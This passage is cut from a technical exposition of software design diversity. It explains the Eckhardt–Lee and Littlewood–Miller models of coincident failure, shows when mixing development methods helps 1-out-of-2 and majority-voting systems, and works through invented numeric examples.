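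Comparing pairs of demands gives the same result. Fast and slow emergencies are in opposite order of difficulty for methodologies A and B, but under either methodology both kinds are harder than a routine demand. When emergencies are rare, a randomly drawn pair is about 400 times as likely to contain one emergency and one routine demand as to contain one emergency of each kind.

We can turn this into a general condition. Call a demand *trivial* if neither methodology can produce a version that fails on it, and let s be the share of demands that are nontrivial. Suppose that, among the nontrivial demands, the average difficulties are a and b and the probability of joint failure is c. Over all demands, the averages are sa and sb and the joint probability is sc. Therefore

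coincident-failure ratio over all demands = sc / (sa × sb) = (c / ab) / s.

The fraction c / ab is the coincident-failure ratio on the nontrivial demands alone. Failures are negatively correlated only if this ratio is smaller than the share of demands that are nontrivial. In the example the ratio is 0.33, so emergencies would have to make up more than about 33% of demands. At the threshold, the covariance would be zero even though both difficulty functions vary.

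The condition is very hard to meet when most demands are routine. Suppose nontrivial demands fall into two equally likely classes, each methodology is k times as likely to fail on its weak class as on its strong one, and each methodology's weak class is the other's strong class. The ratio on these demands is then 4k / (1 + k)², which gives the 0.33 of the example when k = 10. For the ratio to be below the share of nontrivial demands, k must exceed about 38 if that share is 10%, and about 400 if it is 1%. Only methodologies that never fail on the same demand meet the condition whatever the share, because their ratio is zero.

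The condition also helps explain the high ratios in the Eckhardt–Lee examples, where the two methodologies are the same. In the five-demand example, 99% of use goes to a demand on which no program fails. On the other 1%, the average difficulty is 0.58 and the average of its square is 0.37, which gives a ratio of only 1.1. Dividing by 0.01, the share of use that goes to these demands, gives the overall ratio of 110. Likewise, in Eckhardt and Lee's invented distribution, the ratio of 145 comes from a ratio of about 1.5 on the 1.02% of demands that can cause a failure. In both cases, most of the departure from independence comes from the contrast between trivial and nontrivial demands, and little from differences among the nontrivial ones.

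This suggests a safer way to use the pfds in the emergency example. If the engineer could recognise the emergencies and knew that they were 1% of demands, multiplying the failure probabilities within that 1% would give 0.0055² × 0.01, or about 0.0000003. This is a cautious estimate, three times the true value. Testers already divide demands into classes, such as by a system's mode of operation. But the calculation is cautious only if the correlation within the chosen class is negative, and the engineer would need evidence for that too.

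### An example with two types of component

Littlewood applied the same covariance formula to hardware, and his worked example shows the effect of an easy environment. He used invented data, originally from Hughes, for a system with four components that had met 20 demands, and supposed that two components were type A and two were type B. Nothing failed in 16 of the demands. The other four each had a different combination of failures, and Littlewood treated each combination as a separate environment.

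To estimate a failure probability, he added 1 to the number of failures and 2 to the number of trials, which keeps estimates from small samples away from 0 and 1. In the first environment, for example, components of type A had no failures in 32 trials, so the estimate is 1/34, or about 0.03. He estimated the probability of each environment in a similar way.

| Environment | Probability | Failure probability of type A | Failure probability of type B |
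|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| One A failed | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One B failed | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both As failed | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One A and both Bs failed | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For a system that needs only one working component, Littlewood's estimates of the failure probability are 0.0906 with two components of type A, 0.0756 with two of type B and 0.0656 with one of each. The mixed system is the least likely to fail, but the covariance is still positive, because the average failure probabilities of 0.18 for A and 0.16 for B would give 0.0288 if the components failed independently.

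Almost all of this positive covariance comes from the easy environment. For the other four environments alone, the joint failure probability is 0.203 and the product of the averages is 0.219. The ratio is 0.93, so the two types are slightly negatively correlated when conditions are difficult. But these four environments have a combined probability of only 0.32, far below 0.93, so the correlation over all five is positive. The condition is approximate here because the easy environment isn't quite trivial, but the gap is wide enough that the approximation doesn't matter.

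The example shows how to do the calculation and is not evidence about real components. Littlewood says that sorting demands into environments by what failed is unrealistic, and that engineers would instead use their knowledge of the conditions. He also points out that how components behave in each environment is estimated separately from how often each environment occurs, so an engineer can replace the frequencies when predicting for a new setting. Changing the frequencies can change the sign of the covariance. The same two types of component would have negatively correlated failures in a plant that had only the four difficult environments, so whether two designs are negatively correlated depends on where they will operate.

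### Whether anyone could know the sign in advance

For two finished programs, Salako derives a formula for the covariance of their scores that separates the ways in which they can behave:

covariance = P(both fail) × P(both succeed) − P(only the first fails) × P(only the second fails).

Routine demands affect the formula through the probability that both programs succeed, which is close to 1 for reliable programs. Two programs with pfds of 0.001 are therefore negatively correlated only if they fail together on fewer than about one demand in a million, or less than about a thousandth of each program's failures. Salako suggests that the formula may explain why, among Knight and Leveson's programs, the only negatively correlated pairs were those that never failed together. He adds that it isn't obvious how to constrain a development process so that the two sides of the formula balance.

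If an assessor knew in advance that the covariance was negative, they could use the product of the two average pfds as an upper bound on the average probability of joint failure. The multiplication that Eckhardt and Lee discredited would then give a cautious estimate. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify this assumption for a real application at present, and they suggest that negative correlation may turn out to be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity". Littlewood and Miller did calculate a negative correlation from one set of experimental programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

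The main obstacle, as with θ(x) in the Eckhardt–Lee model, is that a real project has far too few programs to estimate θA and θB. Developers sometimes know which mistakes a method tends to prevent, but they seldom know how often the remaining mistakes will cause failures, which also depends on the demand profile. They need this information because routine demands affect the sign of the correlation. Evidence that two methodologies have opposite weaknesses is not enough to determine the sign without an estimate of how much of the system's use is trivial for both.

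In a system with *functional diversity*, the two channels work on different principles and take different inputs. For example, an aircraft may have instruments that estimate its altitude from different physical effects. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this reduces the correlation between physical failures of sensors and actuators, but they do not think it guarantees independence between mistakes in the programs that process the readings. Some events may be hard to program for in both channels, even though the calculations differ, so the two difficulty functions still have to be compared. Littlewood also warns that forcing diversity can create new similarities between the versions, because they have to share more of their high-level design.

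Forced diversity can still be worthwhile when failures are positively correlated. In the example with 99% routine demands, the mixed pair is five times less likely to fail than a pair from one methodology. Routine demands reduce both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The sign of the covariance determines whether an assessor can safely multiply the pfds, not whether a second methodology is worth having. Two real development processes will always differ in some way, but Salako knows of no obvious method for measuring how far they are from identical. He therefore recommends that an assessor who wants to err on the safe side use the Eckhardt–Lee assumptions.

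## Choosing development methods for a system that needs only one correct version

Suppose a company wants a 1-out-of-2 system and can choose between two methodologies, or development methods, A and B. It could use A for both versions, use B for both, or use one method for each. Call these plans AA, BB and AB. The covariance formula compares AB with what independent failures would give, but independence isn't one of the company's options. To choose a plan, it has to compare the average probability that both versions fail under each:

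qAA = E[θA²], qBB = E[θB²], qAB = E[θAθB].

### Mixing is never worse than the average

On any demand, the square of the difference between θA and θB is at least zero, so its average over the demand profile is at least zero too:

0 ≤ E[(θA − θB)²] = E[θA²] + E[θB²] − 2E[θAθB] = qAA + qBB − 2qAB.

Rearranging gives

qAB ≤ (qAA + qBB) / 2.

Salako credits this proof to his supervisor, Lorenzo Strigini. It holds for any two methods and any demand profile, whether the covariance is positive or negative. The gap between the two sides is half of E[(θA − θB)²], so mixing the methods helps unless they have the same difficulty on every demand that can arise. In the earlier example with equally frequent fast and slow emergencies, θA and θB differ by 0.009 on both kinds of emergency. Half the square of that is 0.0000405, the difference between 0.0000505 for AA or BB and 0.00001 for AB.

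A tighter limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products:

qAB ≤ √(qAA × qBB).

The right-hand side always lies between qAA and qBB, so AB can't be worse than both single-method systems, though it can be worse than the better one. Salako shows that the right-hand side is the lowest upper limit that can be derived from qAA and qBB alone, because two methods with constant difficulty reach it.

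### Indifference between methods

Littlewood and Miller assumed *indifference* between the methods, meaning that AA and BB are equally reliable (qAA = qBB). The average of qAA and qBB then equals each of them, and AB is at least as reliable as either pair.

Evidence that two unknown probabilities are equal is hard to get, but Salako shows that a weaker assumption also favours mixing. A manager may be sure that qAA and qBB differ but have no idea which is smaller. If she is equally likely to pick AA or BB, the chance that her system fails on the next demand is the average of qAA and qBB. With AB, the chance is no higher, so she should choose AB if it costs about the same, and she can decide this without estimating any of the probabilities.

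A developer who mixes methods A and B may still end up with a worse system than if she had picked the better method and used it for both versions, but mixing protects her against picking the wrong one. Suppose a system with two B versions (BB) would fail 100 times as often as one with two A versions (AA). By the Cauchy–Schwarz limit, the mixed system (AB) fails at most ten times as often as AA and at most a tenth as often as BB. Even if AB were at that limit, using a single method would have the lower expected failure probability only if her chance of picking A was above 91%.

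### When one method is better than the other

A company may have good reason to think that method A is better than B, for example because its programmers have used A for years. AB is then the better choice only if qAB < qAA, and it is not enough for qAB to be below the average of qAA and qBB. Dividing both sides of qAB < qAA by E[θA] shows that, when a version from A has failed on a demand, a version from B must be less likely to fail on that demand than a second version from A.

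B cannot meet this condition if it is at least as likely as A to fail on every demand. Salako uses this case to show that forced diversity doesn't always help, since the three plans then rank AA, AB, BB from best to worst.

Pairing A with B can be worse than using A twice, even if B's weaknesses are the opposite of A's. With the fast and slow emergencies, A's difficulties were 0.01 and 0.001, and B's were 0.001 and 0.01. If B were twenty times worse on both, its difficulties would be 0.02 and 0.2, and the probability that both versions of AB fail would rise to 0.0002, about four times that of AA. The failures of A and B would still be negatively correlated, with a coincident-failure ratio of 0.33, but B would be so unreliable that a second version from A would be the better backup. AB is the better plan only if B is no more than about five times worse than it was originally.

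A company can also, in theory, do best with two methods that are each worse than one it already has. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) mention this possibility in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*. For example, suppose method C handles fast and slow emergencies equally well, F is strong on fast ones, and S is strong on slow ones.

| Method | Difficulty of fast emergencies | Difficulty of slow emergencies | Average pfd |
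|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| F | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.01025 |
| S | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.01025 |

| Plan | Probability that both versions fail |
|---|---|
| FF or SS | 0.0002 |
| CF or CS | 0.000051 |
| CC | 0.000025 |
| FS | 0.00001 |

A version developed with method F or S is twice as likely to fail as one developed with method C, yet a system with two C versions (CC) fails 2.5 times as often as a system with one F version and one S version (FS). An engineer who started with CC and changed one method at a time would probably never find FS, because going from CC to CF or CS doubles the failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that designers could recognise such a situation in practice.

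### Methods as sequences of decisions

Littlewood and Miller treat a development method as a sequence of decisions, such as which language, algorithm and testing regime to use. Ten decisions with two options each would give 1,024 possible methods, and any two can be compared by counting the decisions on which they differ. Feldt (1998), in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, reads their theorems as advice to make the decisions as different as possible. He adds that Littlewood and Miller warned that their assumptions might not hold in practice.

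The advice can fail when decisions interact. Suppose a project has to choose one of two languages and one of two testing tools. Using language 1 with tool 1, or language 2 with tool 2, tends to leave faults that cause failures on demand x. The other two combinations tend to leave faults that cause failures on demand y. If one team uses language 1 with tool 1, the other team can avoid the same weakness by changing only the language, but not by changing both the language and the tool.

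With more than two versions, the company must also decide how many versions each method should supply. For certain 1-out-of-n systems, which fail only if all n versions fail, Littlewood and Miller found that the best allocation spreads the versions as evenly as possible over the methods. With five versions and three methods, AABBC is therefore preferable to AAABC. The reason is again that a square cannot be negative. On every demand,

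θA³θBθC + θAθB³θC − 2θA²θB²θC = θAθBθC × (θA − θB)² ≥ 0.

The failure probability of AABBC is therefore at most the average of those of AAABC and ABBBC. If the company is indifferent between A and B, meaning that swapping them would not change a system's failure probability, then AAABC and ABBBC are equally reliable and AABBC is at least as reliable as either. By the same reasoning, whenever one method supplies at least two more versions than another, moving one version from the first method to the second cannot make the system less reliable. Repeating such moves makes the allocation as even as possible.

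Using more than one development method can make a system much less likely to fail. Methods F and S are symmetric, so swapping them doesn't change the results. A system of four versions from F fails on about 80 demands in a billion. With three versions from F and one from S, the rate falls to about 2 in a billion, and with two from each, it falls to 0.1 in a billion.

Salako proves a related result for a manager who has as many methods as versions and no preference among them. With three of each, there are 27 ways to assign methods to versions, and six of them use all three methods. A system that uses each method once has a failure probability no higher than the average for the other 21 assignments. This follows because the average of nonnegative numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean. Each method appears equally often across the 21 assignments, so on any demand the geometric mean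 of their failure probabilities is θAθBθC, which is the failure probability of a system that uses each method once.

### How far estimates narrow the range

Some companies have information beyond an assumption of indifference. Salako suggests that failure records for widely used commercial software could be used to estimate the probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) of single versions. He works out how good or bad AB could be for various estimates.

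Suppose an assessor knows the average pfd of each method and also knows qAA and qBB. The variances of θA and θB follow from these, and a covariance can never be larger in size than the square root of the product of the two variances. If rA and rB are the coincident-failure ratios of AA and BB, then

coincident-failure ratio of AB ≤ 1 + √((rA − 1) × (rB − 1)).

With ratios of 101 and 26, for example, the ratio for AB is at most 51. Salako shows that if 1/rA + 1/rB is at most 1, the estimates are also compatible with two methods that never fail together, and here the sum is about 0.05. Even an assessor with perfect knowledge of both single-method systems could therefore say only that AB fails between 0 and 51 times as often as independence predicts.

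The two average pfds alone are even less informative. If some set of demands has a total probability between these two values, then in the worst case AB fails as often as its more reliable version does alone.

Knowing which demands one method's versions often fail on is more useful. For a given average pfd, the worst partner for B is a method whose versions always fail on the demands where B's versions fail most often, however rare those demands are. In the five-demand example, 70% of versions fail on x4, which makes up 0.45% of use. Suppose a second method also has an average pfd of 0.0045. If its versions always fail on x4 and nowhere else, both versions in a mixed pair fail together with probability 0.00315. If its versions fail only on the routine demand x1, which the first method's versions always handle correctly, the two versions never fail together. A manager looking for a second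 team should therefore care most about how it handles the demands that the first team finds hard, even if other demands are more frequent.

### The risk of missing a reliability target

These results concern averages over the versions that teams might write. A developer may worry more about the risk that the system's pfd will exceed the required limit. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) analyse that risk in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* and find that forced diversity performs well when nobody knows which method is better.

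Let a be the probability that a version from method A exceeds the pfd limit, and b the probability that a version from method B does, where A is the better method. A pair's pfd is never higher than that of its better version, so a pair can exceed the limit only if both versions do. If the two projects are independent, the probability that a mixed pair exceeds the limit is therefore at most a × b. This bound assumes the worst case, in which the less reliable version always fails where the more reliable one does, and diversity helps only by giving a second chance at a good version.

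Now suppose that the company leaves the choice to its developers, who pick A for each version with probability α. A version then exceeds the limit with probability αa + (1 − α)b, and the worst case for a pair is the square of that. Comparing the two worst cases shows that forced diversity is the safer policy unless

α > 1 / (1 + √(a/b)).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the worst case is 0.04 for a mixed pair and 0.0625 if developers choose at random. To do as well without the policy, they would have to choose A, the better method, at least two-thirds of the time. If B were ten times as likely as A to miss the target, they would have to choose A at least 76% of the time. The same formula, with qAA/qBB in place of a/b, gives the 91% threshold for the average failure probability.

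Bad choices by developers also raise the worst case more than good choices lower it. In the example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the worst case falls from 0.04 to 0.026 if developers choose the better method 80% of the time, but rises to 0.116 if they choose it only 20% of the time.

The policy is harder to defend when there is strong evidence that A is better. Two versions from A then have a worst case of 0.01, a quarter of that for a mixed pair. The mixed pair might still do better in practice if A and B fail on different demands, but Popov and colleagues know of no theory that predicts how much better. They describe the choice as a dilemma.

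They also give a small example with real programs, written in C and Pascal to solve a mathematical problem called Factovisors. Among programs with a pfd of at most 0.01, 45 of the 217 in C were faulty and 3 of the 29 in Pascal. The two programs failed together on at least one demand in 1.6% of pairs with one program in each language, compared with 2.3% of pairs drawn without regard to language. The 2.3% includes pairs of a program with itself, which make unforced diversity look worse, but without them the figure is still 2.2%.

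Mixing languages helped because it guaranteed every pair a Pascal program, and those were faulty half as often. This is the kind of protection that the worst-case argument describes, though three faulty Pascal programs are little evidence for it. The gain does not seem to come from programmers making different mistakes in different languages. When both programs were faulty, 24% of the mixed pairs never failed together, compared with 40% of the pairs drawn without regard to language.

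### Choosing without knowing the weak demands

People seldom know which demands a method's typical mistakes will affect. This makes it hard for a designer to choose methods with opposite weaknesses, just as it makes it hard for an assessor to determine the sign of the covariance. Littlewood and Strigini, who reviewed the available practices for British nuclear companies, add that a decision about one activity can have side effects on others. Experiments are of limited help because they are expensive and would show how well a decision worked for one system, not whether it would work for the next.

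The inequality for mixed methods holds regardless of which demands each method handles badly. The size of the gain depends on E[(θA − θB)²], which nobody can estimate without knowing both difficulty functions. It therefore seems reasonable to mix two methods that look about equally good and cost about the same. If one method is clearly better, the company needs a specific reason to expect the other to do well on the demands where the better one fails before mixing them.

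Strigini considers the common advice to be "as diverse as possible" insufficient for most practical decisions and sometimes self-contradictory. He and Littlewood suggest separating the teams first, then adding every difference that is cheap, potentially useful and not obviously harmful. When a company can't afford all the remaining options, they offer two criteria, which may conflict. The company can vary the parts of development most likely to cause common failures, or it can vary as many parts as possible in case it has misjudged which ones those are.

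Littlewood and Strigini distinguish decisions by the level they affect: the overall design and algorithms, the code, or the supporting platform of compilers, hardware and operating system. Diversity at one level tends to benefit the levels below it but not the levels above. Teams that use different algorithms will probably also write different code, so one compiler bug is less likely to affect both versions. Using different compilers, however, doesn't help if both teams have misunderstood the algorithm. Many engineers also think that the most dangerous mistakes arise early, in requirements and high-level design, and that existing defences against coding errors are probably sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini broadly agree that functional diversity is therefore worth much more than writing one version in C and the other in assembly language, but they warn that high-level differences can be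 more expensive and harder to apply correctly.

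## Majority voting and the number of versions

The comparison of mixed and single-method pairs assumed that one correct version is enough. That holds for a reactor, which can safely shut down, but not for an aircraft in flight. If three computers don't all calculate the same rudder position, the system must choose one with no indication of which is right, and a natural rule is to follow the majority. Eckhardt and Lee analysed majority voting for any odd number of versions, N, assuming that the voter never fails.

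The models count a system failure whenever most versions fail on a demand, even if the wrong answers differ. If the output is only yes or no, all wrong answers agree and the count is exact.

### The formula for N versions

Once the demand is fixed, the versions fail independently, each with probability θ(x), as in the derivation for two versions. The number of failures then follows the same binomial distribution as the number of tails in N tosses of a biased coin. A majority needs at least m = (N + 1)/2 versions, so the probability that a majority fails on a demand of difficulty θ is

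h(θ, N) = sum over k from m to N of C(N, k) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k versions out of N. The failure probability of the whole system is the average of this over the demand profile:

P(N) = E[h(θ, N)].

With three versions, h is 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³, which simplifies to 3θ² − 2θ³, and therefore

P(3) = 3E[θ²] − 2E[θ³].

The average and variance of θ determine the reliability of a 1-out-of-2 system. The reliability of a vote among three versions also depends on the average of θ³, and votes among more versions depend on the averages of still higher powers. Two populations of programs with the same average and variance can therefore give voting systems of different reliability. The full distribution of difficulty, which gives the share of demands at each level of θ, determines reliability for every N. Eckhardt and Lee call it the intensity distribution.

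### Why a difficulty of one half is the dividing line

Suppose that N versions vote and two more then join them. The newcomers can change the result only if the first vote was as close as possible. If the failing versions had a majority of one, two correct newcomers rescue the system. If the correct versions had a majority of one, two failing newcomers defeat it. Subtracting the probability of the second event from that of the first gives

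fall in failure probability = C(N, m) × [θ(1 − θ)]ᵐ × (1 − 2θ).

The first two factors are never negative, so the sign depends on 1 − 2θ. Adding versions lowers the system's failure probability on demands with a difficulty below 0.5, raises it on demands above 0.5, where most possible programs fail, and leaves it unchanged at exactly 0.5. As N grows without limit, the failure probability approaches 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

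On a demand of difficulty 0.4, a single version fails with probability 0.4 and a majority of three versions fails with probability 0.352, a gain of 0.048. On a demand of difficulty 0.6, majority voting raises the failure probability from 0.6 to 0.648, a loss of 0.048. Voting among three versions reduces the failure probability by θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ), where θ is the difficulty. For two difficulties equally far from 0.5, θ(1 − θ) is the same and 1 − 2θ changes sign but not size, so the gain on one equals the loss on the other.

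Eckhardt and Lee use this symmetry to find a condition under which N versions are on average at least as reliable as one. The condition is that a demand is no more likely to fall in any range of difficulties above 0.5 than in the mirror image of that range below 0.5. For example, a difficulty between 0.6 and 0.7 is no more likely than one between 0.3 and 0.4. The harm voting does on the harder demands is then offset by at least as much good on the easier ones. The condition holds whenever no demand has a difficulty above 0.5.

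If components fail independently, majority voting improves reliability whenever their average failure probability is below 0.5. This condition is not sufficient for software. In the earlier example with five demands, a single version has an average pfd of only 0.0058, but most programs fail on each of demands x3 and x4, whose difficulties are 0.6 and 0.7. Three versions with a majority vote fail with probability 0.0063, slightly more often than one version alone. A 1-out-of-2 system, by contrast, is never worse on average than a single version.

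### How many versions a target requires

Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical difficulty distribution that they thought reasonable for real projects. No demand in it has a difficulty above 0.10, so voting must help, and the formula gives the size of the gain.

| Number of versions | Failures per billion demands | Failures per billion if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,000 | 204,000 |
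| 3 | 17,500 | 124 |
| 5 | 2,290 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 393 | 0.00006 |
| 17 | 0.37 | effectively 0 |

A three-version system has a failure probability of about 0.0000175, nearly twelve times lower than that of a single version. The independence formula predicts 0.00000012, an improvement by a factor of about 1,600. The formula underestimates the failure probability by a factor of 140 for three versions and 27,000 for five, so its error grows with the number of versions.

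Eckhardt and Lee consider a critical application that requires a failure probability below one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently. Under Eckhardt and Lee's distribution, seventeen are needed, since a majority vote of fifteen still fails about 1.3 times per billion demands. Real projects, which have two or three versions, could not reach the target by voting.

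Adding versions mainly removes failures on the easier demands, so the hardest demands cause a growing share of the failures that remain. Only 7 in 100,000 demands have a difficulty of 0.08 or more. These demands cause 3% of the failures of a single version, but about 77% of the failures of a seventeen-version system.

A vote among three is also less reliable than a 1-out-of-2 system from the same population, which fails about 6,000 times per billion demands. Three versions contain three different pairs, and any pair that fails together can outvote the remaining version. When difficulties are low, the vote therefore fails nearly three times as often as a single pair. However, a 1-out-of-2 system is an option only if there is a safe action to take when the versions disagree.

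Eckhardt and Lee also compared much more reliable populations. In the best, one demand in 100,000 has a difficulty of 0.05 and no program fails on the others. In the worst, 7 demands in 100,000 can cause a failure, and their difficulties range from 0.05 to 0.15.

| Population | Average pfd | Highest difficulty | Versions needed for fewer than one failure per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 17 |
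| Best of the reliable populations | 0.0000005 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Worst of the reliable populations | 0.0000055 | 0.15 | 21 |

If failures were independent, three versions from either of the reliable populations would be enough. The programs in the last row are individually 37 times better than those in the main example, yet more of them are needed because one demand in 100,000 has a difficulty of 0.15. For a large voting system, the hardest demands can matter more than the average pfd.

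All these distributions are hypothetical. Eckhardt and Lee chose them because they had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, which they said would be needed to measure the true effect. Seventeen is therefore not an estimate of how many versions any actual system needs, although the formula does not depend on the invented figures. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues later estimated the failure probabilities of multiversion systems by experiment in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991).

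### When more versions stop helping

In other examples, Eckhardt and Lee let some demands have a difficulty of 0.5 or more. As the number of versions grows, the failure probability of the system then approaches

P(θ > 0.5) + ½ × P(θ = 0.5).

A majority vote among an unlimited number of versions fails on every demand on which more than half of all possible programs fail, and half the time on demands on which exactly half fail. In one example, this gives a failure probability of 0.000005. Adding versions lowers the failure probability towards this limit but never below it, so no number of versions could meet a target of one in a billion. To meet it, the developer would have to change the development process, for instance by clarifying a passage in the specification that most teams misread.

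The limit is not always the lowest value. With another of their distributions, the system is best with seven versions, and each addition after that makes it worse. A simpler invented population behaves the same way. Suppose that out of every billion demands, 100,000 have a difficulty of 0.1, another 10,000 have a difficulty of 0.6, and no program fails on the rest.

| Number of versions | Failures on demands of difficulty 0.1 | Failures on demands of difficulty 0.6 | Total per billion |
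|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 6,480 | 9,280 |
| 5 | 856 | 6,826 | 7,682 |
| 7 | 273 | 7,102 | 7,375 |
| 9 | 89 | 7,334 | 7,423 |
| 21 | 0 | 8,256 | 8,256 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The first few additions remove most of the failures on the easier demands. With seven versions, few of those failures are left, and the slow increase in failures on the harder demands outweighs any further reduction on the easier ones. Even an unlimited number of versions is still better than one here, as in Eckhardt and Lee's own example.

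This population also breaks their mirror-image condition, because it has demands at 0.6 and none at 0.4. Voting still helps, so the condition is sufficient for voting to help but not necessary. They also prove that if the condition holds, no finite number of versions can do better than the limit, so a best number such as seven can arise only when the condition fails.

If 30,000 demands had difficulty 0.6, instead of 10,000, a single version would fail 28,000 times per billion demands. A majority vote of five versions would fail about 21,300 times, but this number would approach 30,000 as versions were added. Voting would therefore become worse than using a single version, but only with more than fifty versions. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example and point out that, in such a population, whether voting beats a single version depends on N.

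In their most extreme case, every program succeeds except on one set of demands, where 60% of programs fail. There are no other demands on which voting reduces failures, so three versions are worse than one, five are worse than three, and so on. They call this case perhaps highly unlikely, but it can arise even with good programs. If the set is rare enough, the average pfd can be as low as one likes, and voting still increases it.

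### How forced diversity can harm a vote

For a 1-out-of-n system, a company that is indifferent between its methods should spread the versions over them as evenly as possible. This advice can fail for a majority vote. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that one can construct three methods with equal average pfds for which a 2-out-of-3 system with one version from each method is worse than one whose versions all come from a single method. The single-method system can also be worse than three copies of the same program.

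An example with three equally likely demands is enough to show this. Each method's versions fail with probability 0.9 on two of the demands and never on the third, which is different for each method.

| Demand | θA | θB | θC | Three versions from A | One version from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.972 | 0.81 |
| x2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.81 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
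| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.81 |

A single version fails with probability 0.6, and so does a majority vote among three copies of it. The vote fails with probability 0.648 if it uses three separate versions from method A, and with probability 0.81 if it uses one version from each method.

With method A alone, all three versions are likely to fail on x1 and x2, but the system never fails on x3. Two failures are enough to lose the vote, so a third makes no difference. Mixing the methods spreads the failures more evenly, so that two versions are likely to fail on every demand. If the system needed only one correct version, the mixed design would never fail, because one of its versions always succeeds, while three versions from A would fail with probability 0.486. The mixed design is therefore the best possible choice for that system, even though it is the worst of the three options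 under majority voting.

To see why the earlier proof no longer works, suppose that a version from B is already in place and the company must choose the other two versions from A and C. If B's version handles the demand correctly, the system fails only if both of the others fail. They act as a 1-out-of-2 pair, and mixing their methods helps. If B's version fails, the system fails when either of the others does. Mixing then hurts, because two versions with different weaknesses are more likely to include at least one that fails. On any demand, the failure probability with one version each from A and C is lower than the average for two from A and two from C by

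½ × (θA − θC)² × (1 − 2θB).

For a 1-out-of-2 system, the corresponding gain is ½ × (θA − θC)², which cannot be negative. Under majority voting, the extra factor makes the gain negative wherever θB exceeds 0.5.

A similar calculation compares one version from each method with the average of the three single-method systems. On a given demand, that average minus the mixed system's failure probability is

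(θA² + θB² + θC² − θAθB − θAθC − θBθC) × [1 − ⅔ × (θA + θB + θC)].

The first factor is half the sum of the squared differences between the methods' difficulties, so it cannot be negative. Where the difficulties differ, mixing therefore helps exactly when their average is below 0.5. In the example, mixing does so badly because the average is 0.6 on every demand. Replacing 0.9 with any value below 0.75 brings the average below 0.5, and the mixed system then fails less often than three separate versions from one method. If the value is below 0.5, the mixed system also fails less often than three copies of one program, and less often than two versions from one method and one from another. If the value is 0.01, the mixed system fails about half as often as three separate versions from one method.

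Forced diversity is therefore unlikely to harm a vote among programs that are reliable on every demand. If no demand in the profile has an average difficulty above 0.5, a company that is indifferent between three methods does at least as well with one version from each as with three versions from a single method. The risk comes from demands on which most programs fail. Even if they are very rare, they can account for most of the failures that remain after voting, as x3 and x4 do in the five-demand example.

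Littlewood and Miller concluded that there seem to be no simple rules for designing the best 2-out-of-3 system without constraints that nobody can verify in practice. A limit of 0.5 on average difficulty is one such constraint, because a real project has too few programs to estimate difficulty. In a 1-out-of-n system, the benefit of mixing has the same sign whatever the difficulty of the demand, so the even-allocation rule needs no such limit.

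## What the models average over and assume

The failure probabilities in both models are averages over all the versions the teams might have written. A company puts only one set of versions into service, and that set may fail far more or far less often than the average. The averages also depend on the teams writing their versions independently, which real projects seldom fully achieve.

### The average pair and the pair in service

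A version's *failure set* is the set of demands on which it fails. A 1-out-of-2 system fails only on demands that are in both versions' failure sets. It never fails if the sets don't overlap, and it fails as often as its better version alone if one set contains the other. For programs that are at all reliable, the pair's pfd can therefore lie anywhere from zero to the smaller of the two pfds.

In the earlier example with five demands and four programs, the average pfd of a pair is 0.0037, but no pair has that pfd.

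| Pair | Probability | Pfd of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Program 4 with any other program | 0.42 | 0 |
| Program 4 twice | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 with program 2 or 3 | 0.12 | 0.0045 |
| Program 1 twice | 0.01 | 0.0055 |
| Both versions from programs 2 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.0085 |

For someone who knows only how the teams worked, 0.0037 is the correct probability that the system will fail on the next demand. A regulator who requires a pfd below 0.001 needs to know how likely this pair is to meet that limit. That probability is 51%, compared with 30% for a single version, and it cannot be calculated from the average alone.

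A process with a better average pfd can be worse at meeting a pfd limit. Suppose one process always produces pairs with a pfd of 0.0012, while another produces pairs with a pfd of 0.0001 in 95% of cases and 0.05 in the rest. The second process has about twice the average pfd of the first, but it meets a limit of 0.001 95% of the time, while the first never does. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no study that had found such a conflict in practice, though they could not rule it out.

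They also describe a case in which a second version lowers the limit much more than the average. The average pfd only halves, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but the pfd that an assessor can claim with 99% confidence falls from 0.01 to 0.001. This could happen if even the best versions share a few faults, while the extra faults of the worse versions affect scattered demands and so rarely coincide.

Knowing θ(x) for every demand is not enough to calculate the chance that a pair's pfd meets a limit. Suppose that two demands each have probability 0.001 and difficulty 0.5, and that no program fails on any other demand. In one population, half the programs fail on both demands and half on neither. In another, half fail on only the first demand and half on only the second. Pairs from either population have an average pfd of 0.0005. But a quarter of the pairs from the first population have a pfd of 0.002,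 while no pair from the second has a pfd above 0.001. Littlewood and colleagues write that the difficulty functions and the demand profile completely determine the distribution of the pfd. The example suggests that this is too strong, because the distribution also depends on which failures occur in the same program.

### What an assessor can do without knowing the difficulty

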